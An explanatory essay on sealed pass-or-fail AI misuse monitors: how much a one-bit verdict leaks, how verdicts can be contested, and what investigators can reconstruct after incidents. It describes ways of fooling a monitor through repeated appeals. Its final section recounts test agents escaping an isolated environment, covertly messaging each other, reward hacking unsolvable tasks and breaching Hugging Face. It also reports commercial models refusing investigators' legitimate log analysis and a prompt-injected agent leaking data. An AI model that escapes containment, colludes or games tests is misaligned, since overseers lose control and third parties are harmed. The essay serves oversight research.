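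A pass-or-fail answer can at most double an attacker's chance of guessing the secret, even when some candidates are more likely than others. Suppose the most likely candidate has probability p. The attacker can guess one candidate after a pass and another after a fail. Each had a probability of at most p before the answer, so the attacker's overall chance of being right is at most 2p.

A one-bit answer protects large secrets very well. A model with eight billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, contains 128 billion bits. Someone who smuggled out one bit a day would need about 350 million years to copy it.

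If the monitor can stay silent as well as answer pass or fail, there are three possible outcomes, which carry up to 1.6 bits. If it can choose when to answer, the timing carries information too. The release code therefore has to send exactly one answer at a fixed time, whatever the monitor does.

### Twenty questions

The bound applies to each run, and the bits add up. After k answers, an attacker's chance of guessing the secret can grow by a factor of up to 2^k. For example, suppose an attacker wants to find one person's record in a list of 1,048,576. The attacker asks whether the record is in the first half of the list, then asks about half of what remains, and so on. Each answer halves the number of possible records, so 20 answers are enough to find the right one, even though no run releases more than one bit.

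Beacon, a web service for genetics researchers, answers yes or no when asked whether a collection of genomes contains a particular variant. *Controlling the signal* (Wan, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2017) gives a typical question, whether any genome has nucleotide A at a certain position on chromosome 10. In 2015, two researchers showed that 5,000 answers or fewer might reveal whether a known person's genome was in the collection.

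Later attacks are faster because they start with the target's rarest variants. Oliveira, Sant’Ana and colleagues (2026), in *The Portuguese Beacon*, assume an attacker who already has the target's genome and gets a "yes" for each variant in it. If the target is not in the collection, the chance that somebody else's genome produces the "yes" is

1 − (1 − f)^(2N)

where N is the number of people in the collection and f is how common the variant is in the population. With 2,504 people and a variant found in one of every 10,000 copies of the chromosome, that chance is about 39%. Three such answers in a row would happen by coincidence only 6% of the time. With 100,000 people a "yes" is almost certain anyway, so it reveals very little.

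Oliveira and colleagues simulated attacks on 100 people in a synthetic collection of 2,504. They set a limit at the point where coincidence became only 10% likely. Attackers got 20 answers on average before they reached it, and some got only one. A successful attacker would learn that the target was in the collection, which is private information, but nothing new about the target's genome. The Portuguese service already holds data from a study of colorectal cancer, so a person's presence there suggests a diagnosis.

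To prevent this, the service gives each user a budget of statistical evidence about each person in the collection. When a question would exceed the budget, the service leaves that person out of its answer, which can turn a true "yes" into a false "no". In the smallest collection, simulated researchers got an average of 1.7 correct answers before the first false "no", compared with 32.5 in a collection of 100,000. Five users who pooled their answers could defeat even a strict budget if they knew its exact setting, so the service keeps the setting secret.

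An AI monitor could not copy this method safely. If it sometimes reported "pass" to protect a customer's privacy, the provider could not tell which passes were false. A cap on the number of questions is safer if it does not depend on the data, because then a refusal reveals nothing. The cap should apply to each set of conversations. One verdict a day on a drug company's chats from that day reveals one bit about each day, but a provider that can ask a new question about the same chats every day keeps learning more about them.

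### When the bit is the secret

A one-bit answer can reveal a whole secret if the secret is a yes-or-no fact. Suppose a bank's client is rumoured to be planning a merger, and outsiders consider the rumour as likely as not. An enclave that reports whether the client discusses a merger can raise their chance of being right from a half to certainty, and a trader with that answer would not need to read the conversations.

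No output limit can prevent this, because the limit controls how much information gets out, not what it is about. The parties also need a rule about which questions are acceptable. Chung and Badhe (2026), in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, make a similar argument about AI assistants built into phones and computers. They argue that running a model on the user's device determines only where the computation takes place. An assistant that never sends anything to a server can still combine a calendar with private email, infer something the user never wrote down, and put it in a message to a colleague.

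Chung and Badhe scored the public documentation of four systems, including Apple's Private Cloud Compute, on a scale from 0 to 3. All four scored 1 for limiting the data available to a task and 1 for keeping information within its original context. The scores don't measure how the systems behaved in use. Chung and Badhe also conclude that neither isolation nor attestation shows that a use of data suits the task, and this applies to enclaves too.

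### Noise protects totals better than verdicts

Hiding individuals in a group is less effective than it sounds if the answers are exact. Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024), in *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques*, imagine a company that announces an average salary of $500,000 for its 25 employees. It then hires Rick and announces an average of $505,000. Anyone can now work out Rick's salary:

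26 × $505,000 − 25 × $500,000 = $630,000

A minimum group size, such as the three in the auditor in a box example, has the same weakness. A lab that could get the counts before and after one chat joined the batch could subtract them to learn which kind of chat it was.

Fioretto and colleagues conclude that answers need some randomness to remain private when people combine them. Differential privacy measures how much protection the randomness gives. Adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy.

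Randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys on sensitive subjects, shows how this works. Each respondent secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the respondent flips again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. The answer is therefore truthful with probability 0.75, and the privacy parameter is

ε = ln(0.75 ÷ 0.25) = ln 3 ≈ 1.1

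A "yes" is three times as likely from someone for whom it is true as from someone for whom it is false.

Suppose a monitor treated 10,000 customer accounts this way, and 100 of them really deserved to fail. On average it would report 75 of those as fails, along with 2,475 of the other 9,900. The provider would see 2,550 fails and could correct for the coin flips:

2 × 2,550 − 5,000 = 100

The estimate is right on average, but the typical error in any one round would be about 87. With a million accounts, 10,000 of which deserved to fail, the typical error would be about 870, or 9% of the true number. Adding noise to every answer therefore works only when the pattern is strong. NIST's *Threat Models for Differential Privacy* cites Apple's system for measuring emoji popularity, which produced useful results only for the most popular emojis.

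An enclave can be much more accurate because it can count the true verdicts and add noise only to the total. At the same ε, the reported number would typically be wrong by about one account. A regulator could get a good estimate of how common misuse was without any individual verdict leaving the enclave.

The provider in the drug company's case, however, has to decide whether to suspend an individual account. Of the 2,550 accounts reported as fails, 97% would belong to customers who had done nothing wrong, while 25 of the 100 dangerous accounts would have passed. *Data Analytics with Differential Privacy* (2023) treats deniability as the method's strength, since a person recorded as a "yes" can still credibly claim the record is false. A suspended customer could make the same claim, and the provider would be unable to rebut it.

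Running the monitor nine times with fresh coin flips and taking the majority verdict would be more reliable, giving the right answer about 95% of the time. But privacy losses add up, so ε would rise to 9 × ln 3, or about 9.9. Nine fails in a row would be 19,683 times as likely for a dangerous account as for an innocent one, and the customer could no longer plausibly attribute the result to the coin flips. If a verdict is noisy enough to be deniable, it is too weak to justify a suspension.

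### What the parties still have to trust

These calculations assume that information can leave only through the output. NIST points out that differential privacy offers no protection if somebody breaks into the server that holds the data. A one-bit limit has the same weakness. If an enclave fails, every conversation inside it could be exposed.

Besides relying on the chip's maker, the parties have to accept some risk from side channels, which are indirect traces of a computation such as its timing or pattern of memory use. Metadata, such as the time and volume of requests, may also reveal who is using a service. More oversight can increase these risks. Gloria Z notes that detailed measurements of a chip's activity would help an auditor check how much computing was done, but could also expose secrets.

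How much these assumptions matter depends on the parties. The drug company may reasonably expect its cloud provider to lock the server room and value its own reputation. A state under inspection controls the building and may have influence over the chipmaker, and its rivals are unlikely to accept hardware that comes only from companies in that state. Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest obstacle to using enclaves in AI governance. Some chip designs are now open to inspection, but outsiders still can't see much of the manufacturing process.

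### Compared with what?

A verdict that withholds nearly everything can still be better than no check at all. The Portuguese genetic service applies its budget only to collections that users couldn't otherwise search, so even a few yes-or-no answers are a gain. External tests of AI models are often in a similar position. Bucknall and colleagues observe that developers take part voluntarily and can withdraw if they dislike the terms, which leaves evaluators with little bargaining power. An evaluator who insists on seeing everything may get only ordinary online access, or nothing.

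The comparison is different when somebody already has a right to the evidence. If a regulator can demand a company's records, replacing them with a pass or fail takes away evidence it could have used. Similarly, if a provider that keeps readable conversations for 30 days moved to sealed verdicts, its customers would have more privacy, but its staff could no longer read a disputed conversation when a customer appealed.

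The holder of a secret has an obvious interest in claiming that the only choice is a pass-or-fail verdict or nothing. Anthropic backed down over data retention, which is some evidence that such refusals are taken seriously, though it doesn't show that the customers who objected would have left. Those customers also didn't have to settle for a bare verdict, since they could store the conversations themselves.

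Other arrangements lie between the extremes. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary who sees the whole evaluation and tells each side what it needs to know, although owners would have to give up some control and both sides would have to trust the intermediary. They also propose keeping test questions secret for sensitive subjects such as cyberweapons, while opening less sensitive tests to scrutiny. Anyone who defends a one-bit verdict as better than nothing should explain why these options are unavailable.

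A fair comparison must also include existing checks. Under zero data retention, the drug company's provider can still examine each query as it arrives. If months of sealed passes led the provider to relax those checks, a monitor that missed the weapons work could leave everyone less safe than before.

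## How can someone contest a verdict when the evidence is sealed?

Because misuse is rare, even an accurate misuse monitor may flag mostly innocent people. Suppose a monitor reads 10 million conversations, 100 of which involve misuse. If it catches 95% of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else, it flags 95 conversations that involve misuse and about 10,000 that don't.

| | Fail | Pass | Total |
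|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Acceptable use | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |
| Total | about 10,095 | about 9,989,905 | 10,000,000 |

Fewer than 1% of the flags are correct:

95 ÷ 10,095 ≈ 0.94%

The monitor wrongly fails only one acceptable conversation in 1,000, but it checks almost 10 million acceptable conversations, so it wrongly fails almost 10,000 of them. For even half of its fails to be correct, that error rate would have to drop to about one in 105,000.

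Even after a second check, a fail could still be wrong more often than right. If an independent reviewer upheld 95% of the correct flags and only 1% of the wrong ones, about 90 correct flags and 100 wrong ones would remain. Running the same monitor twice would help even less, since it would probably repeat its mistakes. A person who spent ten minutes on each flagged conversation would need nearly 1,700 hours, and if the evidence is sealed, nobody at the provider is allowed to read it. The people flagged therefore have to do much of the work of correcting errors.

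Appeals can't help with the five cases of misuse that the monitor missed, because nobody appeals against a pass.

### What an appellant needs

To contest a fail, the drug company needs to know that a decision was made, which rule it supposedly broke and what facts the decision relied on. It also needs a chance to answer and a reviewer who can reverse the result. A bare "fail" provides very little of this.

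| Need | The drug company's question | What a bare "fail" supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Has there been a decision against us? | An answer, if the provider passes the verdict on |
| The rule | Which part of the policy did we break? | Nothing beyond the policy the company already had |
| The facts | Which conversations caused this? | Only that they are somewhere in the batch |
| A chance to answer | Where do we send an explanation, and by when? | Nothing |
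| A reviewer | Who can look at the evidence and restore the account? | Nothing |

The last need is the hardest to meet because the provider, which can restore the account, can't read the conversations. The monitor can read them but has no power over the account. If the company calls the provider to complain, the employee who answers knows less about the case than the caller.

### Legal rights to reasons

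European law has dealt with a similar problem in automated credit checks. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in court papers, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. Yet her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, by failing to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court enforcing this ruling then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what information the company had to provide.

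According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's summary of its February 2025 judgment in case C-203/22, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because few people could understand it. It may be appropriate to tell the customer how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

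The Court also ruled that if a company thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or the data protection authority, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot rule out access in every case that involves a trade secret. A provider whose enclave erases everything after each run would have nothing to give the court or authority.

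These rights belong to individuals, so the drug company could not use them, but a person who lost a private account might. The provider could argue that the monitor only gives advice, but the CJEU made that argument harder in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, which also concerned credit scores. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it to start, carry out or end a contract.

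Having an employee approve each suspension might not change this. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes an automated decision as one taken "without meaningful human involvement" and links the GDPR's restrictions on such decisions to an €825 million fine for Uber. An employee who sees only the word "fail" has no basis for disagreeing with it, so their approval would add little.

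Even a good explanation may not show whether the decision was right. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) reports that three researchers in Germany found this limitation in the most popular methods for explaining AI decisions. These methods typically show which inputs raised or lowered a score, and they can do that for a mistaken model too. The facts behind the assessment would have been more useful to CK. If the assessment had included somebody else's debts, for example, she could have shown that without understanding the formula.

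The EU's Digital Services Act gives more detailed rights to users of online services, including companies. Under Article 17, a hosting service that suspends an account over illegal content or a breach of its terms must normally give a statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts and circumstances behind the decision, the legal or contractual ground, any use of automated tools and the ways to challenge the decision. Article 20 requires online platforms, apart from small ones, to accept complaints for at least six months. They must reverse unfounded decisions, and they cannot decide complaints by automated means alone. Users can also take a dispute to a certified outside body under Article 21, though its decisions don't bind the platform.

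A provider that received only "fail" could not write an Article 17 statement, because it wouldn't know the facts behind the verdict. An appeal that an AI model decided alone inside an enclave would not satisfy Article 20. But lawmakers wrote these rules with services such as social networks and online marketplaces in mind, and it is unclear how far they cover a company that sells access to an AI model. The rules are therefore more useful to the drug company as a template for its contract than as a right it can count on.

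The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation, and the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives the current text. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III, and the decision significantly affects a person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right does not apply where other EU law already provides it.

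The right in Article 86 is formally in force, because the Act as a whole has applied since 2 August 2026 and *Article 113*, which lists the exceptions, does not mention Article 86. However, an amendment this summer postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new date for Annex III systems as 2 December 2027. Until then, an organisation could argue that no system yet has the high-risk status on which the right depends. An affected person could reply that Annex III already lists the systems and that lawmakers chose not to postpone Article 86.

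The drug company would gain little whichever argument won. Annex III covers areas such as employment, education and access to essential services, and a monitor that searches a company's chats for weapons work does not clearly fit any of them. AlgoSoc also expects the right to have limited effect because the GDPR's equivalent overshadows it. The GDPR may itself change. Kowalski (2026) reports in *AI Act* that the European Parliament was still considering a draft amendment in August.

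### The gist of secret evidence

Courts have longer experience with evidence that one side cannot see. After the September 2001 attacks, Britain detained foreign terrorism suspects without trial, partly on the basis of secret evidence. Security-cleared lawyers called special advocates could see this evidence and argue on a detainee's behalf, but after seeing it they normally could not discuss the case with the detainee.

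In *A and Others v United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the government could keep evidence secret but required it to tell each detainee enough to answer the case. The Court gave the example of an allegation that someone had attended a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates. The detainee could then offer an alibi or an innocent reason for being there, without learning who the informant was. General assertions would not be enough if the decision depended mainly on secret evidence. Two of the detainees knew that the government accused them of raising money for terrorists, but the evidence linking the money to terrorism was secret, so the Court found that they had not had a fair chance to respond.

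Britain's highest court, then the House of Lords, applied this ruling a few months later in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)*, a case about control orders, which imposed curfews and other restrictions on terrorism suspects. British lawyers call the minimum summary a gist. Lord Phillips pointed out that when the threshold for suspicion is low, a judge may misread facts that the suspect could innocently explain. The judge therefore can't safely assume that disclosure would make no difference. Lord Hoffmann thought the European ruling was wrong and might destroy the control order system, and he agreed only because he had no choice but to follow it.

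The CJEU took a similar approach in *ZZ v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2013), about a man whom Britain had refused entry on security grounds. It held that the state could withhold some of the evidence but had to tell him the essence of the grounds for refusing him. This sets a minimum for disclosure, whereas the Dun & Bradstreet judgment leaves a court or authority to decide case by case how much to disclose.

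Courts don't always require a gist, or summary, of the sealed evidence. In *Home Office v Tariq* (2011), an immigration officer claimed discrimination after he lost his security clearance because relatives had been arrested in a terrorism investigation. A majority of the UK Supreme Court held that he had no absolute right to a gist, partly because his liberty was not at stake. Suspending a company's account is closer to Tariq's case than to detention, so a court might well allow more secrecy.

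The gist cases are still a useful guide to how much a monitor should reveal. An alert that gives only the category "chemical weapons" and the severity "high" is close to a general assertion. An alert that reads "Questions on 3 and 9 March about keeping a nerve agent stable in storage" resembles the training camp example. The drug company could look up the two conversations, find that its chemists were preparing samples for an antidote test, and explain this.

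Telling a company which of its messages caused the fail would also give up much less secrecy than disclosure in a terrorism case, where the state hid evidence from the suspect. The evidence here is the company's own conversations, which the enclave hides from the provider, so identifying them to the company reveals nothing about its compounds to anyone else. It does reveal something about the monitor, which could help a guilty customer avoid detection next time. A provider worried about this could name the conversations without explaining exactly which features set off the alarm, although some customers would still learn from that.

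### Appealing inside the enclave

Rinberg's auditor in a box includes an appeals process that keeps the evidence sealed. The process assumes that if a flag is wrong, something must exist that shows it is wrong. The flagged party has a limited time to produce this counterevidence and can do so in two ways.

The flagged party can contest a verdict in two ways while the evidence stays sealed. First, it can make a small change to the data and have the monitor run again. If a typing error caused the flag, for example, correcting it should remove the flag. Second, it can propose a further question. If a monitor objects to a message because it seems to refer to a public figure, but the name belongs to an internal product, the flagged party could clear up the misunderstanding by asking the enclave to check whether the company uses that name for a product. The enclave evaluates both kinds of evidence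 using prompts that both parties have signed. This should stop the flagged party from using an appeal to get data out, and stop the monitoring party from widening its search.

A dishonest party could keep submitting slightly different changes until one fooled the monitor. To discourage this, Rinberg would publish each plan's ledger, which would record every rejected query, every appeal and every rejected appeal. When an appeal succeeds, a model in the enclave would also write a summary of a few words, such as "Corrected a misspelled name." A party trying to fool the monitor would leave a long series of failures in the ledger, whereas an honest party would leave an occasional correction that worked at the first attempt.

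This process works best when the flagged item is short and its author knows what it contains. In Rinberg's example, a lab's own query sets off a false alarm, and the lab knows what to correct because it wrote the query. The drug company may have to defend several thousand conversations by hundreds of chemists, and it can't tell from a bare "fail" which conversation to explain.

It could try to find the offending conversation itself. If it has kept all 4,096 conversations in the batch, knows the exact question the provider asked and runs a private copy of the model, repeatedly halving the batch would isolate a single offending conversation in 12 rounds.

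But this search could miss a fail caused by two harmless-looking conversations together, because if one fell into each half, both halves would pass. The company also might not know the question, because the ledger doesn't record questions. If the enclave chose its model at random, the company would also need to know which model it used.

A company that could not run these tests privately might run them through the appeals process instead. Its search for the cause would then fill the ledger with rejected appeals, just as a dishonest party's search for a loophole would. But a dishonest party with a copy of the model could practise in private and submit only the version that worked, leaving no rejected appeals in the ledger. The ledger is therefore weak evidence of honesty unless the parties also know who could practise beforehand.

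Even a party that knows what caused the flag may not have evidence to clear itself. The proof might be in the notebook of a chemist who has left, or belong to a client who won't release it. Sometimes no document would settle the matter, because it depends on intent. Someone designing a weapon and someone designing an antidote can ask the same question about the stability of a nerve agent, and an innocent chemist may have only their word as evidence of their purpose.

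Rinberg also assumes the converse, that a correctly flagged party has no exonerating evidence. But a large drug company could have a real antidote programme, with licences and published papers, and one employee using it as cover. All of the company's documents would be genuine, and the flag would still be correct. Changes to the data are even less reliable as evidence. If the employee replaces a nerve agent's name with a pesticide's and calls it a correction, the flag may disappear, but this shows only that the monitor reacts to the name. Somebody has to check that the correction is true, perhaps by comparing it with a laboratory record that the company had committed to before the dispute.

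The provider and the company must both sign any new prompt, so a provider that dislikes the question proposed for an appeal could refuse, and the prototype has no outside person to overrule it. If both sign, a model evaluates the appeal, and if it is the same model that made the original mistake, it may repeat it. The parties could agree in advance on a different model for appeals, and on a person who would see the relevant messages if the two models disagreed.

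Rinberg argues that because appeals are available, the parties can accept a more sensitive monitor, which misses less misuse but raises more false alarms. Suppose a more sensitive setting catches 99% of the misuse instead of 95%, but wrongly flags 1% of acceptable conversations instead of 0.1%. With the numbers at the start of this section, it would find four more cases of misuse and falsely accuse about 90,000 more people. Some providers might accept this in a monitor that looks for chemical weapons if a flag led only to a closer look. It is much harder to justify if every flag suspends an account until its owner proves their innocence.

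A public ledger can itself reveal a secret through the summary of a successful appeal. For example, "Confirmed that the name refers to an unreleased product" would clear the company but reveal that the product exists. Even an entry without a summary may reveal to competitors that somebody accused the company of misuse. The parties could choose each summary from a short fixed list, or let only an appeals body see the ledger.

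### Reasons with a signature

Some designs let a written reason leave the enclave with proof of where it came from. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes one for public agencies that use AI to help assess research proposals. The agency wants to keep its scoring rules secret because applicants who knew them could tailor their proposals to the AI model instead of doing better science. But rejected applicants need a way to check that the agency treated them properly.

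The process begins outside the enclave. Software records a hash of the applicant's original file, then removes anything a human reader could not see, such as white text on a white background that instructs the model to give full marks. It keeps a report of the suspicious material it found and records a hash of the cleaned text. The enclave confirms that it has received that text, adds the agency's instructions and scoring rules, and runs the model. Before anything leaves, the enclave assembles and signs a bundle:

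E = {H_orig, H_can, H_I, H_O, M, A, τ, O}

H_orig and H_can are the hashes of the original file and the cleaned text. H_I is the hash of everything the model received, and H_O is the hash of its output. M is a measurement of the software, model and scoring rules, A is the attestation, and τ is a trusted timestamp. O is the evaluation, with a score for each criterion, written justifications, an estimate of uncertainty and a list of weaknesses.

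An appeals board can use the bundle to settle several kinds of complaint. If an applicant suspects that the agency assessed the wrong file, the board can compare the file with H_orig. If someone changed a score afterwards, the evaluation will no longer match H_O. The agency publishes the hashes of the approved model and rules in advance, so the board can detect whether the agency used a different version for a particular applicant. None of these checks reveals the rules to the applicant.

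The bundle cannot settle a complaint that the model was biased or the scoring rules were poor. The design leaves the decision to a panel of people, who receive the proposal and the AI evaluation together and record where they disagree. That makes an appeal on the merits possible, and the sealed monitor in the drug company's case has no such panel. Bicakci also warns of a conflict of interest if the agency maintains the list of approved versions, and would prefer an independent body to do so. The paper describes an architecture but reports no trial, so how much the reasons would help real applicants is unknown.

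The drug company and the provider could adopt the signed reason without the rest. The monitor would write a short explanation, and the enclave would attach the hashes of the conversations, sign the result and encrypt it so that only the company could read it. The provider would still receive only "fail". If the company appealed, it could show the explanation to a judge or reviewer, and the signature would prove that the company had not edited it. The signature would not prove that the explanation was the real cause of the fail, so the reviewer would also need the messages and could use the hashes to check whether the company had supplied the right ones.

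### Verdicts besides pass and fail

Adding a few categories beyond pass and fail can also make a verdict easier to contest, even without a written reason. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes audits with six possible verdicts for AI companies that increasingly use AI to write their code. Independent auditors would question the responsible researchers in person to test whether they understand the work that AI did for them. A failure would pause any release that depends on that work.

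An audit can be in any of these states:

- Pass.
- Conditional Pass, which comes with a deadline for improving understanding of a less critical part.
- Failure.
- Unable to Assess, if the audit meeting did not take place in time.
- Appeal Pending.
- Remediation Verified, once the auditors have confirmed that the team has fixed the problem.

A verdict with six equally likely states carries about 2.6 bits (log₂ 6). That is still very little information, but it distinguishes situations that a pass-or-fail verdict cannot. If a fault prevented the monitor from opening some of the drug company's conversations, a pass-or-fail system would still have to pass or fail the company. With a verdict of "Unable to Assess", both sides would know to repair the fault and try again.

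If "Unable to Assess" had no consequences, a customer with something to hide could corrupt its own files and never receive a fail. Bodkin and colleagues therefore give it the same restrictions as a failure until the meeting happens. They also keep any restrictions in force during an appeal, unless the team fixes the problem first. This is reasonable for a company that would otherwise release an AI system its staff don't understand. It would be harsher when a monitor's flags are wrong 99% of the time, because most flagged customers would lose their accounts during the appeal without having done anything wrong. A provider could instead block only questions about dangerous chemicals while a case was open.

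In these audits, the auditors assign a category and also write a report that breaks the grade down by topic and connects each finding to evidence. The researchers see a draft and can request corrections, so they can catch factual mistakes before the report is final and anyone acts on it. If they still disagree, a review board can consult the notes or recording of the meeting and may appoint a new team of auditors. The board relies mainly on the original meeting, because a delay would give the researchers time to learn what they should already have known. This requires the auditors to keep their preparation materials and a record of the meeting in tamper-proof storage.

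Without such a record, the extra categories would not help a drug company contest a "Failure". Nobody has yet run a comprehension audit at a leading AI company, and Bodkin and colleagues describe the grading standards as immature. The proposal also relies on people to conduct the interviews and write the reports, so it does not show that a sealed monitor could apply the same categories reliably.

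### When the appeal needs more data than the decision

An appeal can put more private information at risk than the original decision did. Discord, a chat service, checks the ages of some users, and those who thought it had got their age wrong could appeal by sending a photograph of an identity document. In autumn 2025 an intruder broke into a customer service system that a contractor used for Discord. Discord first said the intruder had obtained a "small number" of identity images from users who had appealed an age decision. Days later it said the photographs of about 70,000 users may have been exposed.

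People who claimed responsibility for the breach gave a much higher figure of more than two million photographs, which Discord rejected as part of an attempt to extort money. The two numbers are hard to compare because one counts users and the other counts images, and one person may send several. Both sides also had a stake in the number, since a larger theft would support a larger ransom and a smaller one would do less harm to Discord's reputation. Seventy thousand is the better-supported figure, but it is Discord's own estimate of how many people may have been affected, not a count of documents known to have been stolen.

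Those users had to provide a passport or driving licence just to correct a decision about whether they were old enough. A support system then held a collection of documents valuable to thieves. An enclave could have checked each document, released only "old enough" or "not old enough", and deleted the image once the time for any further appeal had passed. Customer service staff would never have needed the images, though users would not have been protected if the enclave had failed.

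The drug company faces a similar choice on a larger scale. To prove that its chemists were working on an antidote, it might have to hand over laboratory notes about the compound it wanted to hide when it asked for zero data retention. If an appeal means emailing those notes to the provider's support desk, the company may decide it would rather lose the account.

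## What can investigators reconstruct after an incident?

Unlike an appeal, which begins with a disputed fail, an incident can come to light after a long run of passes. Suppose police catch one of the drug company's chemists with a nerve agent after the monitor has passed every daily batch of conversations for six months. Investigators would want to know the sequence of events, the cause, the extent, whether anything similar had happened before, and who knew. The provider can give them a dated list of passes and fails.

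| What investigators ask | What they can learn from the list |
|---|---|
| Sequence: what did the chemist do, and in what order? | When each check took place, but nothing about the conversations |
| Cause: how did the chemist get help, and why did the monitor miss it? | Nothing |
| Extent: were other people or projects involved? | Which batches failed, if the monitor recognised the problem |
| Precedent: had anyone tried this before? | Earlier fails, but not earlier attempts that passed |
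| Knowledge: who knew, and when? | When the provider received a fail, but not what anyone understood by it |

A list of daily pass/fail verdicts is most useful for establishing who knew about a problem. If it contained a fail on 3 March and the account stayed open until May, the provider would have to explain why. The list is weak evidence on everything else, since a year of verdicts holds at most 365 bits, about as much as 46 typed characters.

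The problem is worse with AI agents, models that carry out long tasks using software tools. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue that details such as the user's prompts help explain an incident, and that existing reporting processes are not good enough for agents. One of their examples is an agent that leaks private information because of a prompt injection. A monitor might flag the leak, but investigators would need the text the agent had read to discover that an outsider had planted an instruction in it.

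Two incidents in July 2026 show what investigators use in practice. In both, the organisation running the agents had stored transcripts that people could read, so oversight was not limited to pass-or-fail verdicts. Transcripts record an agent's actions, the results and often its written reasoning. We can therefore check which findings anyone could have reached from passes and fails alone.

### What Hugging Face could see

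Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Over a weekend in July, AI agents broke into its servers. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. Its staff reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. This took hours instead of the usual days.

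Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but they refused to help because the providers' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator studying attack commands from an attacker using them. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers. A model sealed in an enclave could refuse investigators in the same way, so anyone planning to rely on one should test it on realistic attack data first.

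The log did not show who was behind the attack. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their hacking skills in an environment it thought was isolated from the internet. Most of them ran on an unreleased research model. Hugging Face had wrongly suggested that they ran on either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had broken or an unrestricted open-weight model.

OpenAI linked the activity in its own systems to the break-in at Hugging Face on 20 July, a day after an alarm about that activity. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and had come across the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The companies linked the incidents by comparing exact strings of text.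 If each had recorded only a "fail", one for the weekend of 11 July and one for 19 July, they would have had little reason to think the two were related.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish the agents' traces, the full record of what they did, and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* noted in late July that OpenAI had agreed to neither and that nothing obliged it to. Delangue had not sued, and no regulator had ordered disclosure. Hugging Face could reconstruct what had happened on its own machines, but depended on OpenAI to volunteer the rest.

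### What OpenAI's records added

OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. It traces the behaviour back to 20 April, when an agent first wrote a file of its own to Artifactory, an internal service from which agents could install software packages. By mid-May, agents in separate environments were using the service to leave each other notes. One of the first read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By July the agents had turned the service into a message board, found a way through it to the internet, and begun sharing passwords and attack methods. They eventually ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

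The report also shows that people at OpenAI had noticed parts of this earlier.

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The report mentions no response |
| 27 June | An alarm about network scanning, which responders traced to a hacking test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
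| 5 July | An outage, then evidence that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory | Rebuilt the service and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alarm about unusual requests | Stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI learned of the breach only a week after it happened, as Fortune (2026) pointed out, but responders had identified the message board two weeks before the breach. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were not aware of the board or its significance. A log of verdicts could have preserved the alarms of 27 June and 5 July, which would be enough for investigators to ask why testing continued. It would not have shown that responders already knew about the board and their leaders did not.

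OpenAI's explanation of the cause also depended on stored records. The test, ExploitGym, asks agents to attack a program through one specified weakness. No model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, despite many attempts. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, which suggests that agents looked for a way to cheat because they could not solve them. OpenAI then searched millions of earlier runs and found that cheating had increased during the model's training, which had rewarded it in some cases. Pass or fail results for each task would have identified the unsolved tasks, but not what the agents did when they got stuck.

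### Three researchers, six days

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let outsiders examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the result. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They agreed to answer seven questions:

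- Which models took part?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason about it, and did that change?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together?
- Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

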